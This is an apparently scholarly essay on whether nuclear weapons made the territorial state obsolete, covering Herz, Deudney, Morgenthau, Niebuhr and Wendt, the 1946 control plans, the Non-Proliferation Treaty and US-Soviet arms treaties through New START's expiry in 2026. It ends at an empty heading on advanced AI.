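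Deterrence also cannot explain why most states have survived. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and perhaps thirty or forty others have a nuclear ally that has promised to defend them. Around 150 have neither. Deudney points out that a large and growing number of countries could build nuclear weapons with reasonable effort and have chosen not to. Brazil's government, for example, evidently believes its territory is safe enough without them. Such countries depend on distance, good relations with their neighbours, and a general reluctance to reward conquest. None of this would protect them from the climatic effects of a nuclear war between other countries, so Herz was right that they remain exposed.

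### Deudney's theory of destructive reach

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney turned Herz's account of castles and states into a general theory. He argues that people need a common government wherever they can easily destroy one another, and that technology keeps enlarging the area in which they can. He calls this mutual exposure "violence interdependence."

Hobbes accepted anarchy between states because rulers could still keep their own subjects fairly safe and at work. Deudney's theory suggests when that stops being true. Two families in the same village need a government above them because they can kill each other in a night, whereas two seventeenth-century kingdoms separated by mountains could manage without one because they could do each other only slow and partial harm. Once a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour, distant countries are in much the same position as the families.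 Deudney notes that nobody would put a howitzer in the back garden to threaten the neighbours, and he thinks the whole planet is now as small as a neighbourhood.

In a later interview, *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney says that security always requires some restraint on violent power, but that the area this restraint must cover depends on material conditions. A city might once have been large enough to protect its people. In the early modern period they needed a territorial state, and in the industrial age perhaps a union the size of a continent. Nuclear weapons extend the area to the whole world. Deudney credits the novelist H. G. Wells with establishing that technology, as well as geography, determines how closely people's fates are connected.

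The theory explains what has happened poorly. Destructive reach grew enormously after 1945, but the typical political unit became smaller as empires broke up. Craig adds that no powerful supranational body for arms control has emerged, and that institutions restrain nuclear states no more than they did sixty years ago. Political change may just be slow, as it was in Germany after the invention of siege guns, but a theory that allows delays of several centuries is very hard to test.

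Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but block the usual way of doing so. Large states normally formed when one group became strong enough to subdue the others. Nuclear weapons make it easier to destroy an opponent but harder to conquer one, so no state can unite the world by conquest. States also formed to resist outside enemies, and the world as a whole has none. He therefore looks for security in mutual restraints between governments, an arrangement he calls negarchy, instead of a world state.

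This makes the theory more convincing as an account of what security requires, but it removes most of the theory's power to predict, because states may not create an institution even if their security requires it. Deudney still expects either a catastrophic war or some form of authoritative world government, but he gives no date, and neither has happened so far.

### Inadequate institutions that survive

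Herz and his critics were partly arguing about different things. Showing that nuclear weapons have made the state inadequate requires only showing that it cannot do a job its people need done. Showing that the state will disappear also requires identifying something that could do the job better and someone with the power to put it in place. The king with his cannon met both conditions, but nobody has met either since 1945.

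The growth of the United Nations shows that people want states and that governments can keep them going, but it is little evidence that those states could protect anyone in a nuclear war. Deudney argues that the need to build and control nuclear arsenals made governments more secretive, less accountable and more like monarchies. If so, nuclear weapons gave the state more power over its citizens even though they left it less able to protect them.

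*Nuclear Weapons and the Waning of the Real-State* (Deudney, 1995) described the old kind of state as in decline. Deudney once hoped that a nuclear attack, if it came, would shock governments into replacing the present system. By 2016 he was less confident, and thought the use of nuclear weapons might instead lead to more arms racing and further nuclear attacks, with separate states still in charge.

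## Was a world state necessary, and was it possible?

Herz and Deudney both argued that separate states could no longer protect their people from nuclear war, which leaves open what should replace them. Morgenthau concluded that only a world state would be adequate, meaning a global authority with a legitimate monopoly on the weapons needed for major war. Niebuhr doubted that anyone could create one. Morgenthau and Niebuhr could both be right, because a world state may be necessary but impossible to create.

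### The necessity argument

Craig still defends Morgenthau's conclusion. His reasoning has five steps:

1. States live under anarchy, and under anarchy major war is always possible.
2. If major war between nuclear states remains possible, it will eventually happen.
3. Such a war could destroy humanity, so nobody should accept it as a matter of time.
4. Nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons, so scrapping the existing ones would not end the danger.
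5. Lasting safety therefore requires an authority that holds all such weapons and can stop anyone from building more.

The first step is true by Craig's definition of anarchy, so it doesn't show how likely war is. The United States and Canada exist under anarchy, and neither prepares to fight the other. Some people hope that governments will come to see nuclear war as absurd. Craig replies that nothing would stop those governments from changing their minds later. He is right, but this shows only that peace under anarchy isn't guaranteed.

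A possible war need not happen eventually if the yearly risk falls quickly enough, and even a war that is certain to come may be a very long way off. Suppose the risk were 1 per cent in the first year, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on. War would be certain given unlimited time, but it would take about a million trillion trillion years to become more likely than not. Craig therefore needs to show that the risk is high over the next century or two, and we cannot tell from the record since 1949 whether it is.

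His reasoning would also count against a world state. Waltz warned in 1979 that attempting world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war", and rebels might seize some of the central authority's nuclear weapons. If everything possible eventually happens, a world state would eventually have a nuclear civil war. Comparing the two systems means weighing the risk under each, as well as the risk of moving from one to the other. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over a century is about 39 per cent. A world state that cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent would bring that chance below 10 per cent. But if creating it carried more than about a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the century would be no safer. A world state could therefore be well worth having if governments agreed to it peacefully, but probably not if somebody imposed it by threats.

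The third step holds in a weaker form, because a nuclear war could be intolerable without killing everyone, and most would leave many survivors. The fourth is right about knowledge but less so about behaviour, since South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and has not rebuilt them. The problem is harder between armed rivals, because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few would give their owner an enormous advantage over a disarmed enemy. Deudney rejects the last step because he thinks governments could restrain one another without a central ruler.

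### Morgenthau from 1947 to 1961

In 1947, according to Craig, Morgenthau described a world state as a potential "totalitarian monster" whose subjects would have no foreign country to flee to and no foreign army to hope for. But by the 1954 edition of *Politics among Nations*, he was calling the existing state system obsolete and treating a world state as a goal to work towards, although he thought it unattainable at the time. The political theorist Scheuerman, in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, complains that later realists have mostly ignored this part of the textbook. Moses (2012), in *Power, Peace and Community*, counters the common view that realists care only about states by pointing out that Morgenthau gave the subject of a world state a whole chapter.

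In early 1957 Morgenthau told a subcommittee of the US Senate that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government". Without an authority that could inspect every country and punish cheating, each government would suspect the others of hiding weapons, and that suspicion would stop it from disarming even if nobody was cheating.

In 1960 Morgenthau asked how supranational institutions could take control of atomic power without submerging individual nations in "a universal tyranny". Craig reads this as a change of position, from treating tyranny as a reason to reject a world state to treating it as a danger that the state's designers would have to prevent. In 1961 Morgenthau went further and wrote that the threat of nuclear war suggested abolishing international relations by merging all national sovereignties into one world state.

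Morgenthau still thought the Cold War had to end before a world state was possible. In the 1960 edition of his textbook, he argued that states compete in arms because they compete for power, so they must settle the political contest before they can disarm. A world state would have to be stronger than either the United States or the Soviet Union, and neither would submit to it while the other might gain control of it. The only ways around this were for the United States to disarm alone and leave the world to Moscow, or for the West to conquer the Soviet Union. Morgenthau found both unacceptable, so he recommended negotiation and arms control in the meantime.

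He did not expect diplomats to end the contest by themselves. In 1959 he wrote that it would be decided by which side better met "basic human aspirations." He never developed the idea of a world state in detail, and during the 1960s he focused mostly on opposing the Vietnam War. But he did not drop the idea, and in 1975 he was still arguing that supporting supranational institutions was in the American national interest.

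### Was Morgenthau confused?

Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, thought these positions were inconsistent. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* (2012), a review essay on mid-century realism, quotes his charge of "theoretical confusion". Speer argued that Morgenthau described a world even harsher than Hobbes's, in which states lust for power, but then proposed a gentle, gradual remedy in the spirit of John Locke. On Speer's reading, wise diplomacy would somehow turn a precarious balance of power into a moral community, and world government would follow.

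One can consistently believe that the world needs a world state and cannot have one yet, just as a doctor can believe that only a new kidney will save a patient while knowing that none is available. Speer's objection to diplomacy as the remedy is stronger. If states behave as Morgenthau described, it is hard to see why diplomacy would change them.

Morgenthau had part of an answer. Scheuerman shows that he rejected Hobbes's state of nature as a picture of international politics, and thought that states had obeyed international law in most cases for four hundred years. He also admired the functionalism of David Mitrany, a political scientist who wanted governments to set up joint agencies for particular jobs, such as the Universal Postal Union, which has coordinated international mail since 1874. Cooperation would create common habits and interests, and authority might gradually move to the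 agencies. But governments can exchange mail without trusting a rival with their survival, and Morgenthau never explained how cooperation would spread from services like this to nuclear weapons.

Speer also disputed how Morgenthau had used a test from John Stuart Mill. Mill thought a form of government could work only if the people would accept it, would do what was needed to keep it standing, and would let it fulfil its purposes. Morgenthau thought a world state failed all three conditions. Speer replied that Mill had asked for simple answers, not for proof that a complete society already existed. He cited opinion polls in the United States and other Western countries in which support for a world government strong enough to keep the peace ranged from a large minority to a substantial majority. These polls are weak evidence, because people can tell an interviewer they support world government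 without being willing to do what is needed to sustain it, as Mill's second condition requires. The polls also did not cover the Soviet leadership.

Speer traced the supposed confusion to German Romantic nationalism, which saw the nation as a living organism, although he admitted in a footnote that this was speculation. The origin of Morgenthau's belief that a state needs a society beneath it does not show whether the belief is true. Niebuhr had made the best-known case for that belief.

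### Niebuhr on community and fear

After 1945 many Americans joined movements for world federation, and some wanted a constitutional convention to found a world government. In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), Niebuhr objected that governments depend on communities that already exist and can do only a little to create them. He thought that people obey laws mainly because the laws fit their sense of what is right, and that police can deal with a few offenders but not with half the population.

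The federalists liked to cite the American constitution of 1787. Niebuhr pointed out that the phrase "a more perfect union" in its preamble implies that a union already existed. The colonists had fought a war together before they wrote the constitution. He also denied that fear of atomic war could replace such ties. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of no case in which they had formed a community because they feared one another.

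He and Morgenthau thought that a world state would need what scholars call a supranational society, in which people of different nations share the kind of loyalties and habits that hold a single nation together. Morgenthau argued, in part, that people's loyalties within a country cut across one another. Two citizens who vote for rival parties may belong to the same church or trade union, so neither can treat the other as an enemy in everything. Between countries, such ties were far weaker than national loyalty. Citizens also trusted their own political system to be fair enough that they would accept losing in it, and few would extend that trust to a world parliament in which other nations could outvote theirs.

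Niebuhr's argument is too strong as a general account of how states form. Speer cited the American Civil War, in which the federal government held the country together by force when its communities had split. In France, too, the state came long before much of the community. An official survey in 1863 found that about a quarter of the population lived in communes where nobody spoke French, and schools and military service later did much to make these people French. The political theorist Daniele Archibugi goes further, claiming that institutions create the people they govern. But the American and French governments had overwhelming force, and their opponents had no nuclear weapons. A world authority that tried to hold a nuclear-armed Russia or America by force would risk the war it was founded to prevent. A world state would therefore have to rest on consent, which makes Niebuhr's argument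 much stronger in that case.

Western Europe is the most interesting counterexample to Niebuhr's claim about fear. France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority in 1951, largely because French leaders feared another war with Germany. Fear of a common enemy, the Soviet Union, also helped, so the case does not refute Niebuhr outright. Later events support him, because fear of a neighbour was not enough to produce a common army. Six countries signed a treaty to create one in 1952, but the French parliament refused to ratify it in 1954.

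Niebuhr and Morgenthau never said what could unite the whole world in place of a common language, history or enemy. Scheuerman considers this vagueness a hidden strength, because it leaves room for new kinds of loyalty. The vagueness also made their theory hard to use, since a government could not tell from it when the supranational society was strong enough to support a world state.

### Russell's route and Herz's

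Bertrand Russell was less patient, and thought humanity had to submit to an international government, "whether pleasant or unpleasant", or die. Van Munster and Sylvest describe his view of authority as strongly Hobbesian, because he thought it rested on a monopoly of force. In 1954 he compared governments that rejected international rule to the turbulent barons who had resisted central government in the fifteenth century. He hoped the international government would be federal and democratic and would leave local matters alone, but he sometimes came close to giving up liberty for order.

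Someone would have to supply the force. In the late 1940s, while only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell argued that it should use them to threaten the Soviet Union into submission. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, such a threat could lead to a nuclear exchange. By the time Russell made his comparison, no government had the advantage over the others that cannon had given kings over barons.

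Herz, who was revising his ideas about the territorial state in the same years, wanted to begin with what people believed. The superpowers first had to step back from the brink of war, using ordinary diplomacy and limited aims. Meanwhile, people might come to see humanity as a single group facing a common danger, an outlook he called universalism. He expected a "revolution in minds and attitudes", not a mass movement. Until that happened, he thought, detailed plans for a world structure were "theoretical and detached from present realities". He also warned that governments could use the language of universalism to disguise their own interests.

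Herz's approach was much safer than Russell's, but he did not explain how a change of outlook would reach the people who control the weapons. Attitudes have moved somewhat in his direction. In a 2016 GlobeScan poll of 18 countries for the BBC, about half of respondents said they saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their own country, but Britain voted to leave the European Union that same year. People can feel sympathy for humanity and still want their own government to make the final decisions, especially on defence.

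### Did the bomb make realists into reformers?

Craig attributes Morgenthau's conversion to the thermonuclear revolution and the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Scheuerman (2010), in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, sees a realist interest in global reform that began earlier and was more widespread. He argues that mid-century realists had a serious theory of such reform, and that present-day realists who dismiss these ideas as utopian betray their own tradition.

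The dates support Scheuerman's account of when the interest began, and the early arguments had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. E. H. Carr, a British historian who had attacked the League of Nations' supporters as utopians, outlined a plan for European integration in 1942. In 1945 he argued that the nation-state was in important respects out of date, citing economic planning and modern conventional weapons, which had made strategic frontiers less useful. In October 1942 Niebuhr (1942) examined plans for a single global government and rejected both easy optimism and the idea that realists had nothing to contribute. Two years later he wrote that industry and transport were pushing the world towards one community and, eventually, one state.

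Craig is right about what changed afterwards. For Carr and the wartime Niebuhr, a world state was a distant possibility that economic change might bring closer. By 1961, Morgenthau regarded it as a condition of survival. Atomic bombs had partly persuaded him by 1954, before either superpower had long-range missiles, so even in his case the hydrogen bomb was not the whole cause, but it made an existing idea urgent. Lebow finds that Morgenthau came to see the main purpose of his subject as showing statesmen that they had to accept some form of supranational authority.

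### The chance that came after 1989

The events of 1989 to 1991 largely met Morgenthau's condition for disarmament. The Soviet system collapsed mainly because it had failed to meet its people's aspirations, which was the test he had proposed in 1959. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. This is good evidence for his view that arms races follow political rivalry and slow down when the rivalry eases.

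No great power proposed a world state, however. Craig thinks the years of American dominance offered an opportunity to create one, but the United States had little reason to submit to a higher authority when no other state could threaten its position. Russia and China would not have accepted a world state run from Washington. Craig also points out that after 1962 both superpowers had found mutual deterrence an easier way to avoid war. The end of the Cold War therefore removed one obstacle but did not settle who would be in charge.

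Niebuhr would have blamed the lack of a world community. That explains a good deal, but the example of Britain and France suggests it is not the whole explanation. The two countries have strong common habits and no fear of each other. They have been allies for more than a century and were both in the European Union for decades, yet each still keeps its own nuclear force under its own command.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

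The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks the obstacles only delay a world state. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) offers what he calls a teleological theory, which explains a process by the end it moves towards, as one might explain an embryo's growth by the adult it will become. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his theory does not depend on the date.

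Part of Wendt's mechanism is the security dilemma, which drives rivals to copy each other's better weapons. This makes war more destructive and, as Deudney also argues, strengthens the case for organising security on a larger scale. Wendt admits that this would not be sufficient. Mutual assured destruction lets governments avoid a war they could not survive, so they may prefer a permanent stand-off to giving up sovereignty. Hobbes does not solve this problem either, because he explained why people should obey an existing state but not how people who distrust one another could create one.

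Wendt therefore adds a human motive, the desire for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher Hegel. Recognising someone means accepting that their standing limits how one may treat them. People want this as individuals and as members of nations, and Wendt argues that they will resist any order that denies it. As long as states are sovereign, a government can decide on its own that certain foreigners are enemies and kill them, so nobody's recognition is secure until some authority can enforce it.

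He describes five stages, although the world may skip some or slip back. In a bare system of states, governments treat one another as enemies. In a society of states, they accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars. In a world society, they give up war but don't have to help a victim of attack. Under collective security, they all defend each member, but any state can still leave and rearm. A world state removes that freedom. It could be quite loose, with national armies and local politics, as long as governments could use force only with common authority.

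Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that death may be beyond human control, but very little else in social life is. He argues that Wendt both neglects human choice and relies on it. The objection is good because each stage needs governments to learn from costly wars and act on the lessons, and they might not. Wendt says his theory allows for setbacks and outside shocks, just as an embryo can die before it finishes growing. But a nuclear war between great powers would come from the same arms competition that is supposed to lead to the world state, so it would not be an outside shock.

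Wendt's answer on tyranny is also doubtful. He argues that a despotic world state would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. But he concedes that very unequal societies have lasted for long periods, and a despotism with no foreign rivals might last longer still. He expects the great powers, which have the most to lose, to join when weaker states and groups acquire more destructive weapons. North Korea, one of his examples, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States responded with sanctions, missile defences and summit meetings, and showed no interest in placing its own forces under a common authority.

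In a later lecture, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) still called a world state inevitable, but said that the moral case for one was now essential to explaining why it would come. He argued that if power should answer to the people it affects, Iraqis should have had some say over the American invasion of 2003. Giving persuasion a larger role concedes much of Shannon's point, because people who have to be persuaded can refuse.

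In the lecture, Wendt also listed three trends as evidence that history was moving toward a world state. One was the fall in the number of independent political units, from an estimated 600,000 five thousand years ago to fewer than 200. That is an average halving about every 430 years, and at that rate reaching a single state would take roughly another 3,300 years, not one or two hundred. The number has also risen since 1945. Wendt counts this rise as support too, because nations must win recognition before they can freely join something larger. But a theory is difficult to test if both a fall and a rise in the number of states count as confirmation.

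Wendt's other trends are easier to check. He expected the European Union to consolidate further, even in security. Britain has since left, and the remaining members still command their own armies, although they have jointly financed weapons for Ukraine. He also saw the great powers' growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorise their wars as the beginnings of a collective authority over violence. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine without seeking authorisation, then vetoed the Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. In 2003 Wendt had named unauthorised violence by great powers as the main problem for any arrangement short of a world state.

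## International control of the bomb without a world state

Morgenthau thought that complete nuclear disarmament would require a world government. In 1946 the United States had proposed a more limited plan, in which an international agency would take over the mines and factories needed to make atomic bombs while governments kept their other powers. The Soviet Union refused, and American leaders were less committed to the idea than they appeared. Governments later settled for partial controls, which achieved more than seemed possible after the failure of 1946.

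### What the agency would own

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. The others were Oppenheimer and three company executives. In seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They accepted that the American monopoly could not last, and noted a general expectation that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than four years later.

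The consultants did not trust a treaty that only outlawed atomic weapons, even with inspections. The same plants can make material for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. The consultants proposed forbidding governments from running such plants at all. Under this rule, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", as they put it in the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, so any government-run uranium mine would itself be a warning.

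An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, and every reactor or separation plant that could produce bomb material. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no government could know more about them than the inspectors did. Countries could still operate research reactors and some power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be hard to turn into a bomb.

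The Authority would have almost no armed force. A United Nations guard at its plants could be "little more than a token" (chapter on organisation, Atomic Archive). The consultants instead wanted to spread the plants among the major countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war, and its rivals would have similar plants on their own territory. Security would therefore come from early warning and a balance between states, without a global force stronger than all of them.

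The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then production plants, and finally work on explosives. The United States would release its secrets in similar stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The United States could go on making bombs in the meantime, with no fixed date for stopping. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that if the plan collapsed halfway, most of the important facilities would still be on American soil. This was meant to reassure Americans, but it also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

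### Baruch's veto and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but put much more weight on punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate. The five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any penalty, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in cases involving atomic weapons. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the entire control system was working.

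Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. According to an American government paper in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, governments would have destroyed all stocks within three months of ratifying the treaty, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto.

In February 1947, Gromyko presented his objections at the Security Council. He accused Washington of trying to secure a monopoly and of continuing to produce bombs to apply political pressure (*Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14*, 1947). He accepted that a control body might settle ordinary matters of inspection by majority vote, but insisted that punishment stay with the Security Council, where Moscow could block it. A month later he gave the underlying reason, which was that the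 control body would have a majority "on whose benevolent attitude" the Soviet Union could not count, as quoted in the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past).

He had evidence for this, since on 30 December 1946 the Commission had approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Another Soviet diplomat, Andrei Vyshinsky, complained that the agency could "paralyse the development of many countries", according to the National Library of New Zealand. That fear was also reasonable, because the Authority would have chosen where to build the largest reactors for strategic reasons, regardless of a country's need for electricity.

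Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser to his delegation had complained that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Craig argues that news of Soviet atomic espionage had already turned Truman and his advisers against the original plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not enough. In Craig's account, Baruch's version mainly served to put the blame on Moscow.

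### Who disarms first, and who is in charge

Even governments that sincerely wanted control would have struggled with these proposals. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the agreement then collapsed, the Americans would have had both the weapons and much better information about Soviet targets. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. American forces in Europe were demobilising quickly, and OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, explains that Washington saw the bomb as protection against Soviet troops there.

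Rivals can often get around such a problem by exchanging small concessions, since neither side loses much if the other cheats. In 1946 no small concession was available, because the United States had only about nine bombs. The damage from cheating depends on how many weapons the other side has left. Ten hidden bombs would give a decisive advantage over a disarmed country but would hardly matter against one with 1,500 warheads. The last few bombs are therefore much harder to give up than the first few thousand, and Washington and Moscow were trying to start with the last few.

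Even with an agreed schedule, governments would still have had to decide who ran the agency. Baruch wanted an international staff chosen for competence, but in 1946 most of the competent people were American, British or Canadian. Craig argues that the Soviet leaders saw the plan as a Pax Americana, an order the United States would dominate whatever it was called. Keeping the veto would have protected Moscow from a hostile majority, but it would also have let any great power that cheated block its own punishment.

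### Deudney's negarchy

Deudney thinks these difficulties come partly from looking for a ruler. In a negarchy, governments restrain one another through shared institutions, so that no state is free to use force as it chooses and no ruler commands them all. His model is the early United States. Between 1787 and 1861 the states kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and the constitution divided power so that each part of the government could block the others. This arrangement ended in civil war, so the example also counts against his view.

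Deudney answers the fear of world tyranny by arguing that ordinary governments need armies, secrecy and strong leaders partly because they have foreign enemies. A government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, so its designers could deny it most of the means of oppression. He wants this safeguard because governments can kill their own citizens as well as fail to protect them from others.

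Craig doubts that a regime this weak could work. One hidden arsenal would put every disarmed member in mortal danger, so the regime would need the right to search anywhere and the power to stop anyone it caught. A body that could do this to Russia or the United States would be stronger than either, and would in effect be a world state.

His other objection is that the regime would again amount to a Pax Americana. In 2012 Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry called for American leadership of a more liberal and democratic world order. Craig expects Russia and China to reject an American-led regime for the reasons Stalin did. If they stayed out, its members would have to remain armed against them, roughly as they are now. The United States could try to force them in by building a nuclear force able to overcome theirs. That would risk the war the regime is meant to prevent, and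 success would produce an American empire.

This counts more against Deudney's politics than against negarchy. Governments do not have to be liberal to restrain one another. The Soviet Union, for example, signed several arms treaties while it was a dictatorship. Craig's own world state faces the same difficulty, and he admits that the great powers could create one only through compromise. If they trusted one another enough to hand all their nuclear weapons to a common authority, they could surely agree on something weaker. His objection about cheating is harder to answer because it depends on the size of the weapons rather than on who is in charge.

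### Disarmament with the means to rearm

Deudney's 2024 chapter does not discuss Craig's 2019 article, but it describes an arrangement that would meet part of Craig's objection. It would begin with a complete inventory of the uranium and plutonium that could be used in bombs. He thinks the world's supply would roughly fill a school basketball gym, and it gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. Governments would stop producing plutonium, reduce uranium enrichment and dismantle all deployed weapons.

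Members of the union would keep the means to rebuild some of their nuclear weapons. Each would have similar sites, isolated, heavily protected and open to monitoring by the others, where it could reassemble a nuclear force if another government cheated. Deudney calls this a "recessed deterrent". No central body would own the weapons, and members could withdraw from the union. More than one authority would have to approve any use of nuclear weapons, and leaders who broke the rules could face criminal trial. Deudney would also open weapons laboratories to foreign scientists, as the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950.

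The protected sites serve much the same purpose as the internationally owned plants in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because a government that broke the rules would face opponents who could rearm. Suppose it had hidden ten bombs, while its rivals had thirty protected sites and needed three months to rebuild their weapons. It could not destroy all the sites, so it would have to expect eventual retaliation. The rivals would in effect have a slow second-strike capability, and nobody would need a world army to stop the cheat. Russia and China would also have less reason to fear American control, since they would keep sites of their own.

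For those three months, however, only the cheating country would have usable nuclear weapons, and it could threaten to destroy a city if anyone started rebuilding. Schelling raised a related problem in 2009. He expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, many governments would have plans to rebuild them quickly, so any serious crisis could start a race. The winner would be tempted to strike before the others caught up. Deudney's criminal courts would need police who could arrest the president of a great power, since otherwise the threat of a trial would mean little, but police that powerful would be close to the ruler he wants to avoid.

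This arrangement would not satisfy Craig, because nuclear war would still be possible. Deudney has the more modest aim of making nuclear weapons slower to use, which he calls lengthening the fuse. The false alarms of October 1962 were dangerous because armed aircraft and missiles were ready to go. If rebuilding a weapon took weeks, officers would have time to discover that a suspected intruder was a bear, as it was in one of those alarms. Deudney's argument is therefore stronger on accidents, and Craig's is stronger on deliberate cheating. Neither has shown how rivals would get from their present arsenals to the order he wants.

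### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Four states had nuclear weapons at the time, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa disarmed, and in the 1990s Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

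The main instrument of control was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, but committed them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

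The treaty avoided the quarrels of 1946 by requiring much less. Nobody had to decide whether Washington or Moscow should disarm first, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Governments also kept their own mines and enrichment plants, so the treaty relied on inspections, which the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had expected to work badly. Iraq ran a secret bomb programme while a member in good standing, and inspectors uncovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran said its enrichment was peaceful, but Israel and the United States did not believe it and bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025.

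Moscow's position on the veto also prevailed. Baruch had feared that the veto would protect violators, and North Korea has benefited from it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the country's first nuclear test, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored those sanctions.

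The treaty is only part of the reason the number has stayed at nine. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one badly. American alliances protected West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Craig complains in his 2024 interview with E-International Relations that the system does nothing about the great powers' arsenals and has increasingly become an arm of American foreign policy. He has a point, and it suggests that controls can work fairly well when strong states enforce them on weaker ones. But coercion doesn't explain why countries such as Sweden, which had seriously studied building a bomb, accepted the treaty. Each had more reason to forgo the bomb if it could check that its neighbours were doing the same. Waltz would not have counted this as a success,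 because he thought that more nuclear states would make the world safer.

### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union never put their own weapons under an international agency. They negotiated directly with each other and mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count than warheads.

| Agreement | Main limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
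| SALT I, 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977, but both sides continued to observe it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each | Never ratified, but both sides broadly observed it until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
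| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, by agreed counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each, by agreed counting rules | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |

The first agreements did little to shrink the arsenals. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union added warheads, and the world total kept rising until 1986. The deep cuts came only when the Cold War was ending, as Morgenthau would have expected.

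But he and the Joint Chiefs had underestimated how much rivals could do without complete trust. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each country watched the other. The inspections began in July 1988, when Andrei Gromyko was the Soviet head of state. Neither government had a 99 per cent guarantee that the other wasn't hiding missiles. Both could accept the risk because each still had thousands of other weapons, so a few dozen secret missiles would not have changed the balance.

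The treaties lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Deudney argues that they collapsed because states stopped maintaining them, not because arms control failed. That is fair to the negotiators, but Craig's strongest evidence against negarchy is that members can abandon such a regime whenever relations get worse, which is when they most need its protection.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any binding limit. President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, while President Trump called for a new and better treaty. Russia and the United States can both put more warheads on missiles they already have. China has never accepted limits of this kind, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that its arsenal had grown to about 600 warheads by January 2025.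 Governments can respect limits without a treaty in force, as they did with SALT II, but New START had given each side up to 18 inspections a year and regular data on the other's forces. Without that information, each government has to rely more on its own satellites and spies, and has more reason to prepare for the worst.

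## Where advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons and where it does not

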